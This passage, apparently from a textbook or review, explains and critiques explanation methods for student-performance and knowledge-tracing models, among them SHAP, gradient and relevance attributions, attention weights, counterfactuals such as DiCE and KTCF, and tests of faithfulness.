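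Suppose that in Ana's course, every student who misses quizzes also watches little video, and vice versa. The model still ignores video time. A method that accounts for the correlation infers a missing feature from the other one. If only Ana's low video time is known, the method infers that she missed quizzes too, and the model returns 0.30 instead of 0.10. Whichever of the two features comes first in an order therefore gets the credit for both, and the second adds nothing.

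| Treatment of absent features | Missed quizzes | Late submissions | Low video time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation broken | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Filled in from the data | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Missed quizzes and video time now share 0.30 equally. Late submissions now receive more credit than missed quizzes because they come after at least one of the pair in four of the six orders, whereas previously they came after missed quizzes in three. They are therefore credited with the extra 0.30 from the combination more often. The teacher who falsely believed that Ana's video habits had caused the warning would find support in the second row.

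Padi and colleagues describe the choice as one between being true to the data and being true to the model. Filling in from the data has the advantage of running the model only on plausible students. Breaking the correlation creates students who miss quizzes but watch all the videos, which brings back LIME's problem of impossible students. However, filling in from the data requires estimating how every group of features depends on every other, which is hard with 420 features.

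Suppose a second model uses video time exactly as Ana's model uses missed quizzes. In this course, both models give every student the same risk, and filling in from the data gives them the same explanation, with 0.15 for each feature. Breaking the correlation gives 0.35 to missed quizzes in Ana's model and 0.35 to video time in the second. This convention is better for faithfulness because it shows which feature each model uses. A developer needs to know that before the course changes its videos and the two features are no longer correlated. Filling in from the data suits someone who wants to know what can be inferred about the prediction from a feature, such as an auditor checking whether warnings are correlated with a characteristic that the model never receives.

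TreeSHAP offers a version of each. Its "path-dependent" setting handles an absent feature by following both branches of the tree and weighting them by how many training cases went down each. The "interventional" setting takes replacement values from a background sample, which in Padi and colleagues' study was 1,000 training rows per run. The two settings ranked the 13 features almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.989 for the 2012 data and 0.996 for the 2009 data. The sizes of the attributions differed more. In the 2009 data, the average attribution for a student's earlier accuracy on the same skill was 0.360 under the first setting and 0.304 under the second, which moved it from second place to third, narrowly behind response time.

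This agreement is reassuring about the order of the features in that model, but it doesn't settle the general problem. The path-dependent setting takes its correlations from inside the trees, so a feature that no tree uses gets zero under either setting. If Ana's model had been a set of trees that didn't use video time, neither setting would have given video time 0.15, and comparing the two could not have revealed the problem.

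### Irrelevant features with high values

Shapley values can also mislead when no features are correlated. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva defined a feature as relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. They constructed classifiers for which irrelevant features get larger Shapley values than relevant ones.

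This can happen with a different model for Ana's course. Suppose the model gives every student who misses quizzes a risk of 0.70. Students who do their quizzes get 0.90 if they submit late and 0.10 if they submit on time. Because Ana misses quizzes, her risk would be 0.70 even if she submitted on time, so her late submissions are irrelevant.

If all four kinds of student are equally common, the average risk is 0.60, and Ana's predicted risk of 0.70 is 0.10 above it. Learning first that she misses quizzes raises the expected risk from 0.60 to 0.70, and learning that she also submits late leaves it there. Learning first that she submits late raises it to 0.80, and learning about the quizzes then lowers it to 0.70. Missed quizzes get the average of +0.10 and −0.10, which is zero, and late submissions get the average of +0.20 and 0, which is the whole 0.10. Late submissions also rank higher if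 the reference is a student with neither problem instead of the average, with 0.40 against 0.20 for missed quizzes.

These numbers seem to measure correctly how much each fact moves the expected prediction, averaged over the orders of learning them. But a teacher who sees a bar chart headed by "late submissions" will wrongly assume that punctual work would have lowered Ana's risk. One repair keeps Shapley's averaging and redefines *v*(*S*) as 1 if the known facts guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. Missed quizzes then get all the credit, but the computation is much harder. The examples refute any claim that the axioms prevent such reversals. They don't establish how often a model trained on student records behaves this way, and a model in which late work matters only for students who do their quizzes would be unusual.

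### SHAP on tutoring records

Padi and colleagues' boosted trees predict whether a student will answer the next ASSISTments exercise correctly. Exercise difficulty, estimated from how often students in the training data solved the exercise, had the largest average attribution in both datasets. The student's earlier accuracy on the same skill came second in most versions of the ranking. These averages ignore the sign of each attribution, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. The signed values show that a longer gap since the student last practised the skill lowered the prediction in both datasets, while a longer gap since the student last did any exercise lowered it in one and raised it in the other.

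One student had answered all 21 exercises in the test data incorrectly, and the model gave a probability of 0.108 that the next answer would be correct. The largest attributions, in log-odds, were −1.25 for accuracy over the last ten exercises and −1.22 for accuracy on the skill. Each cuts the odds of a correct answer by about 70%. The two features have a correlation of 0.57 in this dataset, and for this student both record the same run of wrong answers, though a tutor might read them as separate reasons. Their combined attribution is easier to trust than how it is split between them. Padi and colleagues tested only their overall rankings for stability, and they caution that a stable ranking does not make any individual student's explanation reliable.

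In one case in the study, attribution did not reveal a serious error in the data. The 2009 file repeats an answer once for every skill the exercise involves, and all the copies carry the same mark. When the researchers first computed "accuracy over the last ten exercises", the ten often included a copy of the answer the model had to predict. That feature had an average attribution of 1.384, the highest of the 13. After the researchers removed the copies, its attribution fell to 0.213, the fifth highest, and they withdrew an earlier finding that the timing of practice dominated in this dataset. The first attribution was high because the model relied on the feature. A separate check of how well each feature alone could predict the mark revealed the leak.

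### Gradients

SHAP needs only the inputs and outputs of a model. A neural network also has an interior that a program can differentiate, and this allows much cheaper attributions. The gradient of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the prediction changes as that input changes slightly. The method that Wang and colleagues tested, Gradient × Input, multiplies the two, based on the approximation

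$$f(x) \approx b + \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

The network makes its prediction in one forward pass, and one backward pass then computes all the gradients. In knowledge tracing, each past answer enters the network as a list of numbers. The method multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products in each list to get one relevance value per answer.

The approximation fails where the output has levelled off. In the tanh network with a single hidden number, a correct answer that raises the state from 0 to 0.76 has a gradient of 0.42, so Gradient × Input credits it with just over half its effect. If the previous state is already 0.9, the credit is 0.015, about a third of the effect. After ten correct answers in a row, each one can therefore seem to count for almost nothing, even though together they produced the prediction.

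Gradient SHAP corrects this by averaging gradients along the way from a reference student *x*′ to the student *x*:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\right]$$

The number α is drawn at random between 0 and 1. For the one-number network, with 0 as the starting point, the average gradient is 0.76, which is the full effect. However, this method again needs reference students and uses unrealistic inputs, since a point between the reference student and the actual student may represent an answer that is 40% correct.

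In *Explainable Machine Learning for Student Performance Prediction*, Lu, Rajendra and colleagues (2026) applied Gradient SHAP to a recurrent network that uses 42 assessment scores to predict whether a student will get at least a C in a data structures course. They warn that the method treats features as separable and can distort attributions when features depend on each other. They therefore used the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − *R*²), to measure how well each score can be predicted from the others. The factor is 10 when the other scores account for 90% of a score's variation. Scores in a single course are likely to overlap heavily, because a student who does well on one homework tends to do well on the next. The network also had only 159 students' data to learn from.

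### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards through the network, but it redistributes the prediction itself instead of computing slopes. It assigns the prediction to the output neuron as "relevance" and then divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing*, applied it to a network that predicts a student's next answer. With the settings they used, the rule is

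$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}\,a_i}{a_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(a_j)}\,R_j$$

where *a*ᵢ is the output of the lower neuron, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight on its connection to the upper one, *a*ⱼ is the total input the upper neuron receives, and *R*ⱼ is the relevance to be divided. If three neurons contribute 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1 to a total of 0.8, and the upper neuron has a relevance of 0.40, they receive 0.30, 0.15 and −0.05. The small number ε keeps the shares from exploding when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

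The network was an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates multiply a signal by a number between 0 and 1. The proportional rule doesn't cover multiplication, so Lu and colleagues gave all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, reasoning that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. This convention leaves out any influence an input has through a gate. For example, if a wrong answer makes the network discard what it had stored about earlier correct ones, the method assigns the wrong answer no relevance for that effect.

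In their worked example, a student had answered seven questions and had a predicted probability of 0.746 of correctly answering the next one, which was on subtraction. Two correct answers on subtraction just before it had relevances of 0.50 and 0.58, and an earlier wrong one had −0.20. Two correct answers on addition had 0.15 and 0.17, while the two questions on the area of a rectangle had only −0.05 and 0.09. A mathematics teacher would expect this pattern. However, the seven values add up to 1.24, not 0.746, so they can't be read as shares of the prediction in the way that Shapley values can. At least part of the discrepancy can come from the constant terms inside the neurons, because the chosen rule does not pass on their contribution.

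Lu and colleagues then applied the method to 34,311 sequences of 15 answers in which the network had predicted the last answer correctly. They counted how often a correct earlier answer had positive relevance and a wrong one had negative relevance. In most sequences, at least 90% of the answers fitted this pattern, which they regarded as partial validation. This result is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that gave +1 to every correct answer and −1 to every wrong one, without looking at the network, would score 100%. The count measures plausibility, and it leaves out the sequences that the network got wrong, where a teacher would most need an explanation.

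Later researchers found further limits to relevance propagation. Wang and colleagues object that it needs rules tailored to each type of network. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Explainable Knowledge Tracing*, report that when researchers moved from ASSISTments to the much larger EdNet dataset, the method still worked but became less effective with more learners and longer sequences. They also warn that the method's relevance scores can reflect spurious correlations.

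Wang and colleagues tested Gradient × Input on five kinds of network, using two ASSISTments datasets. They again began with correctly predicted sequences, so accuracy started at 100%, and deleted the answers with the highest relevance to the prediction. In the 2009 data, deleting five of the 14 earlier answers reduced the recurrent network's accuracy to about 57%, while random deletion reduced it to about 95%. The other four networks fell to between 65% and 71%. Unlike the sign count, this test depends on how the network responds, but removing the most relevant answers may also leave a sequence unlike any in the network's training data.

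The attributions led them to hypothesize that, in all five networks, recent answers on the same skill as the next question matter most and distant answers on other skills matter least. In a network that uses attention, the average relevances of these two groups were about 0.036 and 0.005. To test the hypothesis, they removed every distant answer on another skill. This left 63% of the records in the 2015 data, and one network's accuracy remained at 0.734. The discarded answers were evidently not needed to maintain accuracy for the class as a whole, though predictions for individual students may have changed.

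### Attention weights

Some knowledge tracing networks seem to contain their own attributions. An attention layer compares the next question with each past answer, turns the comparison scores *s*ᵢ into weights that add up to 1, and combines the vectors *u*ᵢ that represent the answers:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad c = \sum_i a_i\,u_i$$

Each weight *a*ᵢ is only one factor in a product, so a heat map of the weights, which many developers present as the explanation, doesn't show how much each answer contributed. Suppose three past answers have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the numbers they multiply are 0.1, 1.0 and 2.0. The contributions are 0.06, 0.30 and 0.20, so the answer with the largest weight contributes least. Weights are also never negative, so they can't show whether an answer raised or lowered the prediction. In a network with several layers, each vector in the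 later layers already mixes information from many answers. Bai and colleagues accept attention weights as an aid in simple models but consider them less transparent in deeper ones.

The dispute over attention weights began with models of text. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often correlated weakly with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce almost the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the alternative weights had been tuned separately for each case rather than produced by a trained model, and that a second explanation does not make the first one false. Their reply weakens the claim that attention can never explain a prediction, but anyone who shows a teacher a heat map of attention weights still has to test whether it explains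 the prediction. According to Padi and colleagues, whether attention counts as an explanation was still contested in 2026. They extracted attention weights from their own knowledge tracing networks to compare with the SHAP rankings, but dropped the comparison because the two shared only five broad themes, too few for a meaningful correlation.

### Causal explainers

In 2023, Li and colleagues published a genetic causal explainer for knowledge tracing. According to Bai and colleagues, it was meant to avoid the spurious correlations that come from relying on gradients or attention scores. A gradient describes how the network responds to a tiny change in an input, and an attention weight is a number computed partway through the network, so neither directly measures what the prediction would have been with a different history of answers. Yu and colleagues describe the explainer as estimating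 causal attributions for the sequence as a whole. Because a sequence can be changed in an enormous number of ways, the explainer searches with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates, recombines and randomly alters them, and repeats.

A causal explainer of this type can at best find which past answers make the network predict failure. A student's wrong answer on fractions may change the prediction without being the reason the student later struggles with decimals. The method works on any deep knowledge tracing model without interfering with its training, but Bai and colleagues note that it requires a lot of computation on large datasets and depends on assumptions that must be validated. Their comparison covered only relevance propagation, LIME and SHAP, on two students' sequences of 25 answers. Relevance propagation scores changed smoothly from one answer to the next, while LIME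 spread the credit more evenly and SHAP concentrated it on the current question.

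## Finding the change that would alter the prediction

An attribution divides Ana's risk of 0.70 among her features, but her teacher may want to know what would have to be different for the course not to flag her. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to her features that would alter the prediction. To find one, a program changes her features in various ways and runs the model on each changed version. Among the versions with a predicted risk below the course's cut-off of 0.50, it keeps the one closest to her actual features.

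| Change to Ana's record | Features changed | Predicted risk | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.70 | yes |
| Watches the videos | 1 | 0.70 | yes |
| Submits on time | 1 | 0.30 | no |
| Does the quizzes | 1 | 0.20 | no |
| Does the quizzes and submits on time | 2 | 0.10 | no |

Either doing the quizzes or submitting on time is enough to clear the flag. The Shapley values of 0.35 and 0.25 rank the two habits but don't show whether changing one is enough, because that depends on the cut-off, which doesn't affect the Shapley values. If the course flagged every student above 0.25, Ana would have to do her quizzes, since submitting on time alone would leave her at 0.30. With a cut-off of 0.15, she would have to change both habits.

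Cut-offs vary in practice. Lu and colleagues used 0.793 instead of the usual 0.5 in their data structures course, because the staff had only nine hours a week to help students and could not follow up a long list of warnings. If the staff of a course hire another assistant and change the cut-off, the same model will produce different counterfactuals for the same students.

### The DiCE objective

With 420 features instead of three, a student has too many changed versions to try. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, searches by gradient descent for *k* suggestions at once:

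$$\underset{c_1,\dots,c_k}{\arg\min}\;\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{loss}\bigl(f(c_i),y\bigr) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(c_i,x) \;-\; \lambda_2\det K, \qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\text{dist}(c_i,c_j)}$$

Here *x* is the real student, each *c*ᵢ is a changed version and *y* is the prediction the search is meant to reach.

The first term is large while the model still gives the old prediction. It falls to zero once the prediction is a little past the cut-off, which for Ana means a risk below 0.27. Doing the quizzes brings her risk below that level, while submitting on time leaves a small penalty of 0.15. Mothilal and colleagues avoided a loss that measures the distance to a perfect score because such a loss encourages large changes. For Ana, it would favour changing both habits when changing one is enough.

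The second term keeps the suggestions close to the student's actual data. For a numerical feature, DiCE divides the change by the feature's typical spread, so that ten extra minutes of video and ten extra sessions don't count as equal. Any change to a categorical feature counts as 1. Neither rule accounts for how hard a feature is to change, but a user can give such features a custom weight.

The third term keeps the suggestions different. With two suggestions at distance *d*, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + *d*)², which is zero if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. Suppose distance is the number of features that differ. "Do the quizzes" and "submit on time" each differ from Ana by one feature and from each other by two, so their diversity is 0.89. Adding "watch the videos" to the second suggestion raises diversity to 0.94 but also raises the average distance from Ana from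 1 to 1.5. With the weights that Mothilal and colleagues chose, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, the pair without the videos scores better. With λ₂ above about 5, the search would add the videos even though they don't affect the model's prediction.

The same trade-off appeared in experiments on bail, income and loan data. DiCE produced nearly the full number of distinct, valid suggestions, while versions without the diversity term produced more duplicates or failures as *k* grew. But DiCE's suggestions differed more from the original person.

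Gradient descent also tends to change many features slightly, so DiCE has a clean-up step that undoes small numerical changes one at a time for as long as the prediction stays altered. The search can be slow. Swamy and colleagues report that the counterfactual methods took about 30 minutes per student on their course models, so they explained 100 students from each of five courses. Explaining all 19,805 students one after another would have taken more than a year.

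Mothilal and colleagues argue that counterfactuals are always truthful about the model because they are its direct outputs. Anyone can confirm one by running the model once, which is an advantage over LIME's approximation. But that run only confirms the prediction for one set of inputs. Doing the quizzes and watching the videos also clears Ana's flag, but that result doesn't show that the videos were unnecessary.

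*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes pairing each suggestion with a card that states its limits. In one example, a decision tree predicts a low income for a person, who could reverse the prediction by getting a master's degree and working 32 hours a week instead of 25. The card adds that working longer hours would also reverse it, but only if the person's education does not go beyond a master's, a limit few readers would guess. Ana's card could state that doing the quizzes clears the flag whatever she does about late work and videos.

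### Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives

The contrastive explanation method also identifies the factors that support the current prediction. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) took the method's two main terms from medicine. A pertinent positive is a factor whose presence is minimally sufficient for a classification, and a pertinent negative is one whose absence is necessary for it. For example, a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever may have flu or pneumonia. If the patient has no sputum or chills, the doctor will probably diagnose flu, so sputum and chills are the pertinent negatives.

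Ana's pertinent positives are missed quizzes and late submissions, which together are enough for a warning, though neither is enough alone. A list of single changes does not show this combination. Ana has no pertinent negatives, because she already has every warning sign. For a classmate who misses quizzes but submits on time, the absence of late work is a pertinent negative, because late work would raise the student's risk from 0.30 to 0.70 and trigger a warning.

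To find a pertinent negative, the method searches for an addition δ to the student's features *x*₀ that minimises

$$c\,f^{\text{neg}}(x_0,\delta)+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\,\lVert x_0+\delta-\text{AE}(x_0+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

The first term falls as the model's score for the original class drops below its score for another class. The next two terms keep the addition small and limited to few features. The last term uses an autoencoder (AE), a network trained to compress examples and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar examples badly, so a large rebuilding error suggests a student unlike any in the data. For pertinent positives, the method instead searches for a small part of the record that gets the same classification on its own.

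*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that computing a pertinent negative is equivalent to computing a counterfactual. The original method's one extra restriction is that it allows only additions, and what counts as an addition depends on how the developer codes the data. If Ana's course recorded "did the quizzes" instead of "missed quizzes", doing them would be an addition, and she would then have a pertinent negative. A black pixel is a natural zero in an image of a handwritten digit, but many student features have no natural zero. For example, a delay of zero hours before watching a lecture doesn't mean that the student did nothing.

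Swamy and colleagues used only the pertinent negatives and converted them into importance scores by multiplying the size of each change by the feature's standard deviation. That made the method comparable with SHAP, but the scores omit the direction of each change. A teacher could see that the number of sessions matters, but not whether it should rise or fall.

### What makes a suggestion usable

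A valid counterfactual can be useless as advice. In the bail data that Mothilal and colleagues used, one suggestion for an African-American woman was to be Caucasian. This helps someone check the model for racial bias, but she can't act on it. DiCE lets a user hold such features constant or limit the range of others. A university would hold age, sex and prior schooling constant when generating suggestions for students, but let them vary when auditing the model.

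Past results are just as fixed, although they seem to be under a student's control. After 24 assessments, the model of Lu and colleagues takes 24 scores as input, so every DiCE counterfactual for it changes a grade the student has already received. Lu and colleagues call this the "prescriptive" view and use the changed assessments as targets for support. They also warn that when scores are correlated, the search may pick a proxy for whatever is holding the student back. A tutor can review the material behind a poor homework score, but the score will remain in the model's input.

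Some changes are possible only together or in a certain order. In the income data, over a third of the DiCE suggestions that changed a person's education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without making the person older. Mothilal and colleagues removed these after the search with a filter that applies known causal rules. A course would need similar rules, for instance that more video time requires at least one session. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) adds sparsity and plausibility terms to a DiCE-style objective, so that the search itself handles part of this filtering. An autoencoder can also help keep suggestions plausible during the search, but Dhurandhar and colleagues left it out for their brain-scan data because they had too few scans to train one. Many single courses would also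 have too little data.

Le, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *From Student Risk Prediction to SC2R*, built these limits into a system for Open University courses. Fourteen or seven days before an assessment, a logistic regression predicts whether the student will pass. The system then searches for the least demanding set of actions, such as reviewing quizzes or attending a support session, that lifts the prediction over the cut-off. A separate program checks that each plan fits the remaining time and a limit on effort, and that it does not change fixed characteristics.

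All 127,972 plans in the main run passed these checks. In a smaller test on 200 cases, Le and colleagues added a rule that the activity must be available in the time left, and one plan in eight failed. The extra rule did not increase the effort the plans required, so measuring effort alone would not have revealed the problem. The plans were also unstable, with a stability score of 0.656 under small changes to the input and only 0.228 after retraining. A student halfway through a plan could find that the retrained model produces a different one.

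### Why valid suggestions can conflict

One person in the income data was a 22-year-old woman who worked 45 hours a week. DiCE suggested four sets of changes that would raise her predicted income. One cut her hours to 33 and made her older, married and a white-collar worker. Another raised her hours to 57, gave her a professional degree and made her married. Both are valid because the changes apply together, and the effect of her hours on the prediction depends on the other changes. DiCE's diversity term also gives a better score to suggestions that are far apart.

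Ana's two suggestions conflict more mildly. The first would clear her flag even if she kept submitting late, and the second would clear it even if she kept missing quizzes. Both statements are true of the model, but no teacher would want to endorse either habit. Showing only one suggestion hides the conflict without removing it, since another run may return a different suggestion. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) found that slight changes to the input shifted DiCE's suggestions more than those of a rival method. Two students with nearly the same record could therefore get quite different advice.

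### KTCF: counterfactuals for knowledge tracing

In knowledge tracing, a counterfactual is a different history of right and wrong answers. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *KTCF*, start from a student who got the latest question wrong, as the network had predicted. Their method searches for earlier wrong answers that, if they had been right, would have made the network predict a correct answer. It minimises

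$$\mathcal{L} = -\log f(X^{\text{cf}}) + \lambda_{\text{spar}}\sum_t \mathbb{1}\bigl[r_t \neq r_t^{\text{cf}}\bigr] + \lambda_{\text{kc}}\sum_{j} d(kc_j, kc_{\text{target}})$$

The first term falls as the predicted probability of a correct answer on the changed history *X*ᶜᶠ rises. The second counts the changed answers. The third adds up the distance in links from each changed concept to the target concept on a map of related concepts. After every step, a mask restores all the answers that were originally right, so the search can only turn wrong answers into right ones.

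Kim and colleagues tested KTCF on XES3G5M, a mathematics dataset with 18,066 students and a map of 1,175 concepts, using a deep knowledge tracing model that predicted 82.5% of test answers correctly. They randomly chose 200 students who had answered more than 45% of questions wrong, and compared KTCF with DiCE and the older method of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), which has no diversity term. The searches can start from random answers or, in KTCF's best version, from the real answers with added noise.

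| Method and starting point | Prediction altered | Answers changed | Right answers made wrong | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter, random | 72.5% | 67.4 | 40.5 | 3.8 |
| DiCE, random | 88.0% | 75.6 | 35.3 | 2.6 |
| KTCF, random | 72.0% | 54.0 | 0 | 4.7 |
| KTCF, real answers plus noise | 93.0% | 49.8 | 0 | 3.0 |

The zeros are an improvement for students, since nobody should be advised to unlearn something. But the mask guarantees them, so they are not evidence of a better search. DiCE can also limit what may change, but it evidently ran without this limit. The starting point also explains much of the difference in success. From random answers, KTCF altered the prediction less often than DiCE. Kim and colleagues tried the other two methods from softer starting points and found them more sensitive to the settings. On a second type of network, DiCE succeeded for 98.5% of students and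 the noisy version of KTCF for 93.0%, although another version of KTCF reached 99.5%.

An average of 50 changed answers is weak evidence that the search finds small changes. Each history has about 200 answers, so 50 changes rewrite a quarter of it. These students each had about 90 or more wrong answers, so changing a random half of those would already mean at least about 45 changes. One possible reason for the high number is that a count of changes moves in whole-number steps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The algorithm also lacks a clean-up step like DiCE's, which restores answers one by one while the prediction stays altered. Adding one might shorten the list considerably.

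### From a changed history to a study plan

KTCF then turns the changed answers into an ordered list of topics. It collects their concepts, adds the target, and finds the shortest route on the map between every pair. Starting from the target, it repeatedly moves to the nearest concept not yet on the list. It then reverses the list so that the plan ends with the target. For one student, the plan ran from "two quantity and times" through basic periodic arrangements, cycle problems and variation questions to the target, which was finding the number of terms in an arithmetic sequence. Reordering cut the total distance from 23 links to 21.

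In another example, the target was telling leap years from other years. KTCF listed four other topics, all probably relevant: odd and even numbers, the modulo operation, calendar cycles and counting multiples. The DiCE list had 20 entries, including magic squares and treemaps. After reordering, the KTCF plan was 26 links long and the DiCE plan 79, which Kim and colleagues interpret as a lower study burden for KTCF. The difference comes entirely from KTCF's shorter list, since its topics were slightly further apart on average. The links on the map have no direction, so the order reflects closeness and may put a topic before its prerequisite. The four published examples have between 5 and 13 entries, far fewer than the average of 50 changed answers, so a typical struggling student could face a much longer plan.

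Kim and colleagues call the result actionable because it contains only changes from wrong to right, but students cannot change their past answers. A student who follows the plan will study the suggested topics and answer new questions, which adds to the history and leaves the old mistakes in it. The network's prediction for that longer history may be higher or lower than for the rewritten one. Kim and colleagues could have tested this by adding correct answers on the suggested topics to the end of the original history and running the network again, but they report only the rewritten histories. They also do not compare the plans with a simpler list of the student's wrong answers on the concepts nearest the target, which a teacher could draw up without a counterfactual search.

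Even if the new answers raise the prediction, the student may not have learned anything. Copied answers raise it as much as understood ones, because the network's input is the same for both. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, simulated a model that predicts programming skill. Counterfactual explanations advised applicants only to polish their GitHub profiles, for instance by adding more commits, and almost none of those who followed the advice became qualified. KTCF's advice to study related topics is more sensible, but Kim and colleagues base their support for it on ordinary teaching practice, citing Benjamin Bloom's mastery learning. They leave the effect on students' learning to a future user study.

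## Measuring whether an explanation matches the model

Researchers can't check an explanation of a large model against a full table of the model's outputs, as they can for Ana's, so they have to test its faithfulness indirectly. Every test they use can give a high score to an explanation that misdescribes the model, and several can give a low score to a correct one.

### Agreement between surrogate and model

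A surrogate makes its own predictions, so it can be tested by running it and the model on the same students. Its fidelity is the share of students for whom the two predictions match. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this test to the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.

Raw agreement is a weak measure when most students get the same output. Suppose a support vector machine flags 20 of 100 students. A surrogate that flags nobody matches it for the other 80, so its fidelity is 80%, but it explains nothing about the flags. A second surrogate that flags 15 of the 20, plus 20 students the machine did not flag, matches the machine for only 75 students, although it captures much of what triggers a flag. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0 for the first surrogate and 0.39 for the second. Reporting agreement separately for flagged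 and unflagged students would also reveal the problem.

An explanation can match every prediction a model makes and still misrepresent how the model works. Suppose that missed quizzes and low video time always coincide in a course, and that Ana's model uses missed quizzes but not video time. A decision tree that splits on video time will match the model's prediction for every student, even though the model does not use that feature. This case violates Jacovi and Goldberg's assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they use the same reasoning process.

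The relevant measure for LIME is how closely its surrogate agrees with the original model near the student being explained. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, advises checking this because LIME's weights describe the surrogate and may not describe the original model. Shapley values need a different check because they add up to the prediction by construction. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) lists this property, called completeness, among the established measures of faithfulness. Completeness is weak evidence of faithfulness, since an explanation that attributed all of Ana's 0.60 to her video time would also be complete.

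### Deleting the top-ranked features

A deletion test replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest with neutral values and measures how much the prediction changes. An insertion test starts from a neutral record and adds those features back. For Ana, replacing the missed quizzes lowers the predicted risk and replacing the low video time doesn't, so the explanation that her teacher found sensible doesn't match the model.

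Deleting features one at a time can miss some that matter. Suppose a model flags any student who misses quizzes or submits work late. Ana does both, so deleting either feature alone leaves her flagged, and each looks irrelevant until the tester deletes both. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume the parts of an input contribute independently.

Deletion also creates records unlike any in the training data. If a student in the online course logged in 14 times in week 3 and watched three hours of video, setting only the number of sessions to zero produces a record of someone who watched three hours of video without logging in. Padi and colleagues explain that the measured change then mixes the loss of information with the effect of an unfamiliar input. The second effect can dominate in a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, whose output for such records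 is close to a constant whichever features the tester deletes.

The result of a deletion test also depends on the neutral value that replaces a deleted feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the definition of an absent feature as one of five choices behind attribution methods, and a deletion test requires the same choice. If SHAP fills absent features with other students' values but the tester uses zeros, a correct attribution can score badly. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) uses several faithfulness metrics because they often disagree.

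### Removing features and retraining

One way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to delete the top-ranked features from the training data too, train a new model without them and measure how much worse it predicts. Padi and colleagues did this with their boosted trees for ASSISTments. They compared removing the features with the highest SHAP values with removing the same number of features at random. The table gives the area under the ROC curve on new students. With all 13 features, the area was 0.777 for the 2012 data and 0.786 for the 2009 data.

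| Features removed | 2012, top-ranked | 2012, random | 2009, top-ranked | 2009, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.780 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.757 | 0.739 | 0.772 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.750 | 0.693 | 0.762 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.688 | 0.594 | 0.710 |

Removing the features SHAP ranked highest lowered the score more at every step than removing random features. Because random removal is a weak baseline, Padi and colleagues also tested rankings by split gain, which measures how much each feature improves the trees during training, and by permutation importance, which measures how much worse the model predicts when a feature's values are shuffled. Both did about as well as SHAP overall. After seven removals from the 2012 data, the permutation ranking had lowered the score to 0.586, and the SHAP ranking only to 0.632. The experiment supports the claim that SHAP found features the predictions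 depend on, but not the claim that it is more faithful than methods that need less computation.

The retrained model also differs from the model being explained, and it can replace a deleted feature with a correlated one. If missed quizzes and low video time always coincide, deleting either one doesn't reduce accuracy, so the test can't distinguish a true explanation of Ana's warning from the false one.

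Retraining tests are good at finding mistakes in the data. Padi and colleagues first estimated a skill's difficulty, for each answer, from all the other answers on that skill. They left out the answer itself to prevent a leak, but this caused one. If 60 of 100 answers are right, the other 99 average 59/99 when the omitted answer is right and 60/99 when it is wrong, so the trees could infer from the feature whether the answer was right. Skill difficulty rose to 36% of the total attribution, and the score on new students fell from about 0.77 to 0.63. The removal test failed until they changed the encoding.

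### Stability

To test stability, a researcher changes a student's record slightly, or reruns the explainer on the same record, and compares the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg consider such tests better at disproving faithfulness than at proving it. An explanation can also be right to change after a small change in the record. For example, if the predicted risk jumps when a student misses a third quiz, the explanations for two and three missed quizzes should differ.

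Some measures can hide a change that a teacher would notice. Many researchers use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights are proportional. The narrow LIME surrogate gave Ana's missed quizzes a weight of 0.50 and her late submissions a weight of 0.40. If a second run swapped these weights, the most important reason would change, but the cosine similarity would still be 0.98.

Padi and colleagues compared rankings across different random splits of the students and found average rank correlations of at least 0.992. Each training set contained 70% of the same group of students, so any two shared most of their members and the splits were not independent. The researchers say the most consequential work their study left undone is testing the explanations for individual students.

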